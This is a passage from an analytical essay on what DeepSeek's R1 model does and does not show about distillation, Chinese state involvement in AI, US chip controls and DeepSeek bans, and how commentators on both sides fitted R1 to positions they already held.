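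Mahmood argues more broadly that independent work would have been very unlikely to keep China a steady few months behind, whereas distillation would do so naturally. But the lag has not been very steady, since Epoch AI found that it ranged from four to fourteen months. Following a leader's published research would also keep a laboratory some months behind. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced o1, and knowing that an approach works saves a competitor from spending money on many that do not. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation has sped up Chinese AI, and Taboga likewise treats its effectiveness and cost as unresolved.

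### What follows if the allegation is true

OpenAI had a commercial interest in making the accusation. The Taipei Times points out that free Chinese models threaten companies that charge for theirs and have spent billions on data centres. In March 2025, two months after R1's release, OpenAI sent the White House a submission proposing policies for American AI, which said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The accusation also gave OpenAI a convenient explanation for why a small Chinese company had come so close to o1. These interests don't make the accusation false, but they are a good reason to want to see the records.

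Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic reply that American laboratories trained their own models on other people's books, articles and code, often without permission, and that authors and publishers have sued them for it. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The critics' complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it does not help to decide whether R1 is evidence of independent ability, because a model can depend on a competitor's work even if the competitor behaved badly.

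If DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models to make R1, R1 is weaker evidence that a Chinese laboratory could have reached the same level without learning from American models. Distillation should weaken the evidence most for R1's writing, conversation and practical programming, less for its mathematics, and least for the engineering. A chatbot's answers might help to train a model, but they would not have taught DeepSeek's engineers how to run V3 efficiently on 2,048 chips with a slow interconnect.

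Even then, R1 would only partly support the claim that Chinese laboratories advance mainly by taking American work. R1's decisive method was reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. OpenAI had kept the details of its version secret, and DeepSeek worked out its own and published it. The claim fits the laboratories of 2026 better, but "mainly" is still too strong if distillation saves several months for companies that also design and train their own models.

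The allegation also matters for the chip controls. Anthropic argues that people wrongly took Chinese progress as proof that the controls had failed, when much of it came from American models. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and that this strengthens the case for restricting them. The first point is reasonable, and would help defenders of the controls explain R1. The second is less convincing for a campaign the size of DeepSeek's. When a Chinese laboratory sends questions to Claude, chips in the provider's data centres generate the answers, and the laboratory needs its own chips only to train on them.

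Distillation therefore gives Chinese companies some of the benefit of American computing power without importing any chips. If it gains them several months, the United States cannot preserve its lead with chip controls alone and must also limit who can use its best models. That is difficult because companies want to sell those models to as many people as possible. Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped with distillation, and that virtually all of China's leading laboratories were still using the technique.

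## Whether R1 showed a Chinese state race for advanced AI

The Chinese government was probably not behind R1. A private company made the model with a hedge fund's money, and nearly all the known government involvement came after the release. The dispute over distillation does not settle the question, because a Chinese company could copy American models on its own initiative. Since R1's release, the government has tightened its control over Chinese AI, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's forecast that China would mobilise once it recognised the importance of AGI. But most of the government's actions look more like control than mobilisation.

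R1 could not have confirmed or refuted the separate claim that whichever country leads in advanced AI gains decisive power over the others.

### Who paid for R1

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, and by 2019 it ranked as China's top hedge fund, CSIS reports. By mid-2022 it had spent more than 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology companies, owned as many advanced chips. High-Flyer had a financial reason for buying them. Liang said in 2023 that it had wanted to find "a paradigm that can fully describe the entire financial market". DeepSeek began that year with AGI as its stated aim, and Liang said High-Flyer could supply the computing power and "ample R&D budgets".

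So at least one Chinese laboratory was trying to build AGI in 2024. But Helberg said that "China is racing towards AGI" to justify a government programme in response, and Liang's ambition supports his claim only if Beijing shared or funded that ambition. High-Flyer would have been an odd company for Beijing to back, because part of its business was high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. The practice is politically controversial in China, and the authorities banned it for a time.

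*US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) calls DeepSeek "state-subsidized". DeepSeek may get tax breaks or local grants, as many Chinese technology companies do, but the public evidence suggests that High-Flyer funded V3 and R1. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described DeepSeek as "a foreign, privately-owned company" in an order against it. DHS had good reason to mention state ownership if it knew of any.

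The Chinese state did help more broadly. DeepSeek's technical team seems to have studied and trained almost entirely in China, where most universities are public. China's 2017 AI strategy also set a goal of "major breakthroughs in basic theories for AI" by 2025, and CSIS thinks DeepSeek's work is exactly what the strategy called for. But this is weak evidence that the state directed DeepSeek's work, because the goal was so broad that some Chinese company was likely to produce a fitting result within eight years.

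### The House committee's report

The best-known official case against DeepSeek is *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 16 April, three months after R1. The committee called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and listed four findings. Two concern DeepSeek's use of distillation and restricted Nvidia chips, and a company could use both for purely commercial reasons. The other two concern users' data and censorship. The committee wrote that DeepSeek's development followed "common Chinese Communist Party (CCP) tactics", but none of its four findings is that Beijing funded or ordered R1.

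The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that Washington has designated a Chinese military company. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, that company is China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. Chinese law requires companies to give the government data on request, so the risk to users is real, but a Chinese shopping app would pose much the same risk. The risk also applies only to DeepSeek's own app, website and programming interface. People who run R1 on their own computers need not send DeepSeek anything.

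In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was already sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. But the official spoke anonymously, and DeepSeek did not answer questions about its privacy practices.

Researchers also found ordinary security flaws. Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices in February 2025 in an order that cited studies showing DeepSeek sent some data unencrypted, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. DHS later cited an analysis by the security company NowSecure, which found several critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. Anyone who intercepts unencrypted data can read it, including criminals and other governments, so the lack of encryption looks more like hurried engineering than a surveillance plan.

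The committee also reported that DeepSeek's chatbot changed or withheld its answers 85% of the time on subjects the Party considers politically sensitive, according to The Federalist's *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025). The Taipei Times (2025) reported this as "up to 85 percent of responses", which is far too broad, because the figure covers only questions about subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights in China. CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives roughly four times as often as American models did.

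DeepSeek censors in two ways. Automatic filters remove answers in its own chat service, and training biases the model itself. Only the bias comes with the downloaded weights, and other developers can reduce it with further training, as the American search company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025.

The committee itself said that Chinese law requires this censorship. Rules in force since August 2023 oblige every company that offers a public chatbot in China to uphold "core socialist values". R1 would therefore have avoided the same subjects whether or not Beijing was racing to AGI, so its censorship is not evidence of a state race.

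### Claims of military use

American officials have also accused DeepSeek of helping China's armed forces. The House committee wrote in its newsletter *The Select* (2025) that Chinese military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to generate code, write in foreign languages and develop models that might be used for cyber warfare and surveillance. The State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations, and that the company appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify those records.

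Anyone may download R1, so a Chinese army institute could use it without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. A mention of DeepSeek in a procurement record may mean only that a buyer wanted software that ran on its models. The official's more serious allegation was that DeepSeek's support "goes above and beyond open-source access". If DeepSeek provided technical services to army research institutes, as the official also alleged, it was a willing military supplier. That would still not mean that the army directed its research, since a military can simply buy AI from private companies, as the American military does.

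In January 2026 the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). But Nvidia gave that help in 2024, when, Moolenaar conceded, there was no public sign of military use. He wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek "as a legitimate commercial partner" (reproduced by LexisNexis). This timing is what one would expect if the military took an interest after DeepSeek had succeeded, though a secret relationship would have looked the same from outside.

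| Evidence | What it best supports |
|---|---|
| User data goes to China | Risk to users' data |
| Security flaws in the app | Risk to users' data |
| Censorship of political subjects | Ordinary legal control over a company |
| Reported sharing of data with surveillance agencies | Legal control and a risk to data, if true |
| Army institutes use DeepSeek's models | State use of a finished product |
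| Reported technical services to army institutes | Military cooperation, if true |
| Accounts linked to China praised R1 online | State interest once R1 was out |

The last row comes from the research company Graphika, whose findings the House committee cited. None of this evidence shows that the government gave DeepSeek money, chips or orders to build AGI before January 2025. Evidence of that would have confirmed the claim that China was already racing.

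### What Beijing did after the release

Aschenbrenner predicted an enormous future effort "if and when" the Party recognized the importance of AGI, so R1's origins do not count against his claim. R1 might have prompted that recognition.

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek quickly. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, so officials must have invited him because of earlier work. On 17 February he was among the technology executives who met President Xi Jinping. CSIS reports that at that meeting Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Xi he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. That sounds like mobilisation, but it was aimed at chips, which American export controls had made a priority well before R1.

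Local governments, including districts of Shenzhen, began using DeepSeek's models for paperwork and public enquiries within weeks of R1's release. This spread an existing product through the bureaucracy but did little to advance frontier AI. National policy has also focused on putting AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 aims for applications such as smart devices and AI agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027.

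The reported limits on travel fit Aschenbrenner's forecast better. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, and The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding some DeepSeek employees' passports. Governments and companies seldom limit people's travel in these ways unless they think those people have valuable knowledge.

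Beijing went on to restrict money and technology as well as people. Potkin (2026), in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, describes a series of steps that year:

- In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.
- In early June the authorities tightened their control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.
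- Over the following weeks the Ministry of Commerce led talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, open ones included.

Officials at the talks also raised the idea of limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. A panel of Chinese legal experts had already proposed that the government restrict the most sensitive models to domestic use or bar their public release.

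The rules Beijing actually proposed were milder. On 16 October it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through programming interfaces. A foreign company could keep querying a model in China but might not be able to run a restricted one on its own servers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, six days after the draft was published, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas. So Beijing wants to decide which models leave the country, but it still allows DeepSeek to release its models abroad.

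The Chinese government now recognises the value of AI, but it is much less clear that it is racing to AGI. Sources told a Chinese publication that DeepSeek postponed work because it was short of cash and computing power, and in November 2026 it still faced a long wait for Huawei's best chips. A crash programme would surely have given the country's most famous laboratory priority. Beijing also held up about 600,000 H200 chips, which Chinese laboratories could have used at once. That delay makes sense if the government wants a domestic chip industry in ten years' time, but very little sense if it expects AGI to prove decisive within two years.

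China could also be running a secret programme. Aschenbrenner did not say when Beijing would recognise the importance of advanced AI, so a slow start does not refute him. But he predicted a huge national buildout, and tighter controls on exports and travel do not amount to one.

### Whether Washington's reaction played a part

In November 2024, a commenter on Lovely's article feared that American talk of a race would start one. R1 seemed likely to make that happen, because it alarmed Washington and gave Beijing a national champion to protect.

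The timing gives only limited support to the idea that the American reaction to R1 pushed China into a race. Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and other executives four weeks after R1's release. By then a few American states had banned DeepSeek from government devices, but the House committee had not yet published its report on the company. Washington did not stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China until April. The self-sufficiency drive led by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was a response to chip controls that began more than two years before R1.

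American conduct influenced Beijing more clearly in 2026, but R1 was not the main reason for that conduct. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Beijing held its talks on restricting Chinese models during the same few weeks. Two of Potkin's sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, and that Washington might use it against China. American restrictions and capabilities both gave Beijing reasons to treat AI as a security matter. Neither can explain the April Manus order, which came before the June restrictions, although Anthropic had already announced Mythos.

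The US and Chinese governments may well be pushing each other towards a race. If so, R1 was one of several causes, and probably a smaller one than the chip controls or Mythos.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. Italy's data protection authority acted against the app at the end of January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia soon barred it from government systems. South Korea restricted it on government computers in February over fears of data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In the United States, the state governments of Texas, New York and Virginia acted first, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced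 bills against the use of DeepSeek and other Chinese models on state devices. A federal law of December 2025 covered the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

The DHS order, the broadest American measure so far, bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, along with other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies and individuals may still use these products.

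DHS dated the order 24 July 2026 but did not publish it until 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before DHS published the order.

DHS argued mainly that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, that Chinese law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems, and that whatever federal employees typed could become useful intelligence. This is a sensible reason to keep the app off government computers, but it does not apply to American products that run DeepSeek's weights on American servers, which the order also covers. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) makes a similar point. For these products, DHS relied on the more speculative argument that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Hidden flaws are possible, and hard to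 find in billions of weights, but DHS would need evidence about DeepSeek's models in particular to show that they are likely.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied on the day of publication that China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). A more combative editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), objected that DHS relied on words such as "may" and "might", and boasted that a new DeepSeek model had just taken first place among open models in a web programming ranking.

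The complaint about "may" is partly fair, but the newspaper went too far in claiming that nobody had ever found DeepSeek to pose any of the risks, since NowSecure had found flaws in the app. The newspaper's boast is also irrelevant, because DHS was trying to protect federal computers, and such an order can succeed without slowing DeepSeek down.

Neither side's argument depends on a state race. DHS would have the same worry about any popular Chinese chatbot whose maker has to obey Chinese law.

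### Why R1 cannot test the stakes claim

DeepSeek built R1, an openly downloadable model at o1's level, with a strong base model, a few thousand chips and a good training method. It could have done this whether or not a far more capable system will one day win wars, so R1 is not evidence for or against Aschenbrenner's view of the stakes.

OpenAI had already shown how quickly models can learn to reason, with o1 in September 2024 and o3 in December. If that progress made superintelligence look closer, it did so before R1. R1 added that the method was cheap and that a Chinese company could use it, but neither fact bears much on how useful superintelligence would be to an army.

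A better reply is that a claim can become more pressing without becoming more probable. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody gives the stakes claim a 40% chance and a close race with China a 30% chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance of a close race for decisive power is then 0.40 × 0.30, or 12%. If R1 raises the chance of a close race to 63%, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the combined chance roughly doubles to 0.40 × 0.63, or about 25%, while the chance of the stakes claim stays at 40%.

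This can reasonably change what a government does. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 60 if both claims are true. Before R1, its expected benefit was 0.12 × 60, or 7.2, which is less than its cost. After R1, the expected benefit is about 15, so the precaution is worth taking. People who became more alarmed after R1 were therefore not necessarily confused, provided they already gave the stakes claim some credence and had other grounds for it. Someone who gave the stakes claim no chance would have no reason to act differently.

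The reply does not establish which precaution a government should take. Aschenbrenner wanted a larger lead, partly to give the United States time to make its systems safe. Tegmark thought racing itself was the danger. A close rival makes an agreement to slow down more valuable but also harder to trust. Both men could cite R1 as a reason for urgency.

A close race also makes a decisive lead, which was part of Aschenbrenner's picture, less likely. Since 2023 the American lead has mostly been a matter of months, and he thought a lead that short would be decisive only if AI improved itself very fast. If it does not, his claim about leads of one to three years could be true but irrelevant, because no country would get a lead that long.

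Mythos is more relevant to the stakes than R1. Potkin's sources described Chinese officials who feared what Washington could do with a model that China did not have. Their fear does not prove that such a model gives a country decisive power, and hacking is only one part of military strength. Evidence of what countries achieve with a lead, and of how well others defend themselves, could eventually settle that question.

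## Whether R1 was fitted to positions already held

Few prominent people who had taken a public position on Chinese AI before January 2025 abandoned it after R1. Most treated R1 as a new argument for what they already wanted. Eleven days after the release, the technology writer Breunig (2025) suggested in *DeepSeek as a Power Object* that people's opinions about DeepSeek mostly reflected their own hopes and worries. A "power object", a term he borrowed from Donna Haraway, is something people recognise as important but do not fully understand, so they project their own concerns onto it. His other examples include DNA and nuclear power.

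Projection is one explanation for why people kept their views after R1, but R1 may also have given them little reason to change. Retrofitting an event means presenting it as support for a position one would have held whatever had happened. People can do this sincerely, and the position may still be true. Retrofitting is a fault in how someone uses an event, and it doesn't determine whether the event supports the claim.

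### If DeepSeek had failed

A simple test is to ask whether someone who drew a conclusion from R1 would have drawn the same one if DeepSeek had spent the same money and released a model far worse than o1. Both sides of the argument over chip controls have trouble passing it.

| | If DeepSeek had failed | After DeepSeek succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of controls | The controls work, so keep them | The controls have gaps, so tighten them |
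| Opponents of controls | China is no threat, so the controls are needless | China manages anyway, so the controls are futile |

The middle column can be partly checked, because people had written about the controls while most Americans still thought Chinese AI was weak. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025) appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 6 January 2025, two weeks before R1. Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger wrote that the controls "appear to have been effective". Their evidence was that the head of a leading Chinese AI company had recently called the chip embargo his main obstacle.

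They did not name DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, but the complaint closely matches one he had made in July 2024. If they meant Liang, Amodei had used DeepSeek's difficulties as evidence for the controls about three weeks before he argued that its success was not evidence against them.

Opponents were just as consistent. Global Times' *China’s self-strengthening is the best response to all forms of containment* (2024), an editorial from early December, conceded a "significant gap" between China and the leaders in high-end chips. It still maintained that American restrictions would only spur China on, and gave satellite navigation as a precedent: China built its own system, BeiDou, after the United States restricted access to American geospatial data in 1999. Two months later the newspaper had a better example, and ran the headline *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder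 innovation* (2025). ("Small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies.)

People who wanted cooperation with China could also cite R1. *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* argued that large amounts of compute no longer gave the United States the lasting advantage many had expected. If DeepSeek had failed, the same people could have said that the United States had nobody to race against.

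Drawing one conclusion from opposite results is not always a mistake. It is a mistake if the conclusion is a belief about the facts, such as "the controls are holding China back". Probabilities have to satisfy this equation:

probability now = (chance of success × probability after success) + (chance of failure × probability after failure)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody was 60% sure the controls were holding China back and thought DeepSeek had a 30% chance of matching o1. If DeepSeek's failure would have raised the 60% to 66%, its success has to lower it to 46%, because 0.30 × 0.46 + 0.70 × 0.66 = 0.60. Nobody can consistently expect to become more confident whether DeepSeek succeeds or fails.

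Recommendations are different. A doctor may reasonably continue a treatment if the patient improves and increase the dose if the patient doesn't, provided that some other result would make the doctor stop. So Amodei could reasonably recommend tight controls both before and after R1. But he had treated one company's shortage of chips as a sign that the controls were effective. He should therefore have treated a strong model from that company or a similar one as at least a small sign that they were not, but his essay made no such concession.

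### Five positions before and after

| Speaker | Before R1 | After R1 | What changed | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Controls work; close the gaps | Controls matter even more | The argument | Competes with DeepSeek |
| OpenAI | The US lead is not safe; build more | The lead is narrowing; build more and protect access to data | The argument, and one request | Fewer rules, more data and data centres |
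| Nvidia | Controls drive buyers to other suppliers | Controls have failed | The argument | Sells the chips |
| House committee | Tighten controls | Tighten controls and restrict DeepSeek | The argument, and a new target | Its remit is rivalry with China |
| Chinese state media | Controls only spur China on | DeepSeek proves it | The argument | Speak for the government |

None of the five reversed a conclusion. In March 2025, Amodei's company, Anthropic, asked the White House to tighten the chip controls (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*).

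Nvidia's case against the export controls depended little on R1. A week before the release, the company objected that the Biden administration's "last-minute policy" on chip exports would push other countries towards alternative technologies, according to China Daily. In May 2025, Jensen Huang called the controls a failure at Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan. His reasons, DW (2025) reports, were that Chinese companies were using technology developed at home, that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in about four years, and that Nvidia had lost billions of dollars. He expected that market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. The lost sales show that the controls hurt Nvidia, but not whether the controls slowed Chinese AI.

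The House committee recommended stricter export controls in December 2023, more than a year before R1, and again in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek. A year later, its chair, John Moolenaar, cited different evidence, a new $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case, at a hearing described in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. He said that the United States had to keep a "decisive lead".

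American officials had also settled on a race with China before R1. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration came to worry after ChatGPT's release that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. They chose to use chips to slow China down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that officials had privately said they calculated every move to keep China from winning. It also quotes the criticism that many promoters of the race stand to gain from it through investments and looser regulation.

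Those interests help to explain why people held on to their conclusions, but they don't show whether the conclusions are right. They also explain why the argument comes up in disputes that have little to do with Chinese models. In Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, experts say the suggestion that China is meaningfully driving American opposition to new data centres is far-fetched.

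### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI left the clearest record, because it published its requests a week before R1 and again two months later. OpenAI (2025) described its Economic Blueprint of 13 January 2025 as a set of proposals for extending America's global leadership in AI. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, presented them partly as a way to keep ahead of China, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (2025). *Star-Spangled AI*, a critical review by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that OpenAI wanted complete exemption from state safety rules and offered very little in return.

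On 13 March OpenAI answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. It asked for relief from state laws, export rules that would spread American AI abroad, freedom to train on copyrighted material, help with data centres and power, and faster adoption of AI by the government. Lehane wrote in the covering letter that all of these came from the Blueprint except the copyright proposal, which was an update. So by the company's own account, its requests did not originate with R1.

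OpenAI used R1 as "a gauge of the state of this competition". It judged the model's reasoning to be at best equal to that of several American models, and concluded that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". This assessment was more specific than anything Altman had written in 2024, and the later record supports it. Elsewhere in the submission, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's advances showed that America's lead was "far from guaranteed". Altman had used the same three words about American leadership in July 2024, months before R1 was released.

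One of Altman's predictions fitted R1 badly. He had written that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on the scientific, medical and educational benefits of AI, but DeepSeek gave its best model away. In the submission, OpenAI treated this as a further reason for alarm, calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and saying that its users gave up privacy and security. If hoarding AI and giving it away are both signs of the same threat, neither is evidence of it. Altman was writing about governments, however, and in 2026 Beijing did begin to consider limits on releasing Chinese models.

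The privacy warning applied to DeepSeek's own services, not to downloaded copies of R1. OpenAI also proposed that America's closest partners ban Chinese-made models that create security risks. Wiggers (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models* that it was unclear whether the proposed ban covered DeepSeek's online service, its downloadable models or both.

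OpenAI relied on China most heavily in its copyright request, arguing that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not. R1 is weak support for this argument. Its base model learned from an enormous amount of text, but its reasoning came from rewards for correct answers, a method that needs problems with checkable solutions far more than it needs additional books and articles. Authors and publishers were already suing OpenAI, which gave it another reason to want the change.

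OpenAI's tone towards China hardened between the two documents. In 2024 Altman wanted the United States to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue" about global rules. The submission proposed a tier of countries, led by China, with no access to "democratic AI systems". R1 may have contributed to the change, but so may the new president. *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race* suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to talk about beating China in order to align themselves with the incoming administration.

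### Who took credit for DeepSeek

Chinese state media also fitted R1 to an existing story. In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) studied two months of coverage on the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The material was 27 commentaries in Chinese, totalling about 65,000 characters, and 15 articles from the Italian edition. Lupano used software to find terms unusually frequent in the Chinese commentaries compared with a large sample of Chinese web text, then read the passages closely.

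The most distinctive term was "Chinese-style modernisation", followed by terms for private business. The commentators presented DeepSeek as a national achievement guided by the state, played down the role of individuals, and urged entrepreneurs to serve the Party's goals. They relied on the idea of a "strong country", which official writers had already applied to culture, education, sport and space. The boasting was more open in the Italian articles, which used the phrase "technological powerhouse". The study covers one newspaper and only 15 Italian articles, so it is better evidence of the Party's preferred story than of what Chinese people thought.

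The available evidence suggests that a hedge fund paid for R1, so OpenAI and the People's Daily both exaggerated the role of the Chinese authorities. OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled to make it look dangerous, while the newspaper's commentators credited the Party to share in the success.

In March 2025 Global Times accused Americans of fitting DeepSeek to a view they already held. Its article *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* called their warnings about DeepSeek a "version update" of an old story about a Chinese threat. The charge applies to several American speakers and equally to the newspaper's own use of DeepSeek.

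### People who changed their minds

Altman changed his mind about open models rather than about China. In a Reddit Q&A on 31 January 2025, he said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models and needed a different strategy. In August the company released two open-weight models, its first open language models since 2019. OpenAI had to give something up to make this change, so it is more convincing than a new argument for something the company already wanted. DeepSeek was probably not the only cause, as Meta and others had been putting pressure on OpenAI with open models for two years.

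In his interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei added DeepSeek to the few American companies he counted as competitors at or near the frontier. In his essay, he called it "geopolitically significant" that a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. He did not present this as a great surprise, since Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably China's most capable laboratory for more than a year.

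People who favour a hard line on China also disagreed with one another. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, where Pottinger chairs the China programme, carried on its website a Hinrich Foundation (2025) article, which concluded from DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment" that Washington's strategy of denying China technology was not working. The article shows that R1 had not persuaded everyone in that camp to ask for more controls, though it does not establish that its author had changed sides.

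Many Americans had assumed that China was years behind in AI, and R1 gave them good reason to drop the assumption. They were probably the largest group to change their minds, but few had published their earlier view, so a comparison of public statements misses most of them. It mostly covers companies, committees and newspapers that had already committed themselves to a policy.

### Four readings of one chip

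*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and ordinary internet users in the United States and China wrote about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. It draws on American government documents, articles from the Chinese state news site Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The paper summarises the main way each group described the Nvidia chips behind R1.

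| Texts | What the chip meant |
|---|---|
| American government | A chokepoint that leaks |
| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed |
| Reddit | Nvidia's share price |
| Zhihu | China's continued dependence on CUDA |

On Zhihu, engineers who cheered DeepSeek's success also pointed out that the company still relied on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips. Xinhuanet, by contrast, wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI.

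The four readings are largely compatible. The controls could have leaked and failed to stop DeepSeek while DeepSeek still depended on an American company whose shares had just fallen. Only the two official readings support a policy, and in each case it is one the government already had. Zhihu users had no such policy to defend, which may be why they noticed something inconvenient for Xinhuanet.

Liu and Widder think the official arguments are circular. Officials cite a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. Their example is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made because of American controls. A Chinese laboratory did well with it, and the House committee took this as a reason for more controls. Liu and Widder found a similar pattern with data centres. R1 seemed to need far less compute than its rivals, but American officials responded by calling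 for data centres to be built faster.

The circle explains how a policy can survive almost any event, but it does not show that the policy is wrong. American officials might have been right to call for more data centres, and Nvidia's later sales suggest that demand for computing was growing. Liu and Widder go too far when they write that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes". People can dispute whether either government is racing, but they can measure the months between an American model and a Chinese one of similar ability. Because the study covers only texts written after R1, it can show that people read the event differently, but not what they would have written if DeepSeek had failed.

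### The Sputnik comparison

On 26 January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder report that within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the comparison in the chamber and called R1 a "wake-up call". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch alarmed Americans, and within a year the United States had created NASA and was spending far more on science education.

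The comparison to Sputnik fits the public reaction well. Specialists knew in 1957 that the Soviet Union was planning a satellite, just as specialists in January 2025 knew about V3, but in both cases the public noticed suddenly.

The comparison with Sputnik fits the technology poorly. The Soviet Union reached orbit first, and the United States followed 119 days later with Explorer 1. DeepSeek was the follower in 2025. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, so by that measure it resembles Explorer 1 more than Sputnik. Sputnik was also a government project, launched on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, while R1 came from a private company that published its method.

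People used the Sputnik comparison to argue for different things. Schumer wanted Congress to do more about AI. Bangkok Post's *DeepSeek’s ‘Sputnik moment’ exposes holes in US chip curbs* reported that the chip controls might have accidentally helped DeepSeek. Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies and who opposes heavy regulation of them, had also called R1 "a profound gift to the world", though few Americans had described Sputnik that way. Petersen (2025), in *DeepSeek’s AI*, advised readers to examine this sort of language as critically as the claims about the model.

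CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* denied that R1 was a Sputnik moment, but still read too much into it by suggesting that Beijing had probably orchestrated it. The evidence was that three other Chinese laboratories had announced models to rival o1 at about the same time, just before the Lunar New Year. The holiday is a simpler explanation, since companies everywhere hurry to finish work before a long break. All of these laboratories had also been able to study o1-preview since the same day in September, which could also help explain the timing.

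### When an unchanged conclusion is reasonable

People are right to keep a conclusion if an event is weak evidence about it, or if their theory had already predicted the event. Amodei made both arguments. He thought that a model trained on a few thousand chips had little bearing on whether China could obtain millions, and that anyone following the trend should have expected V3's cost.

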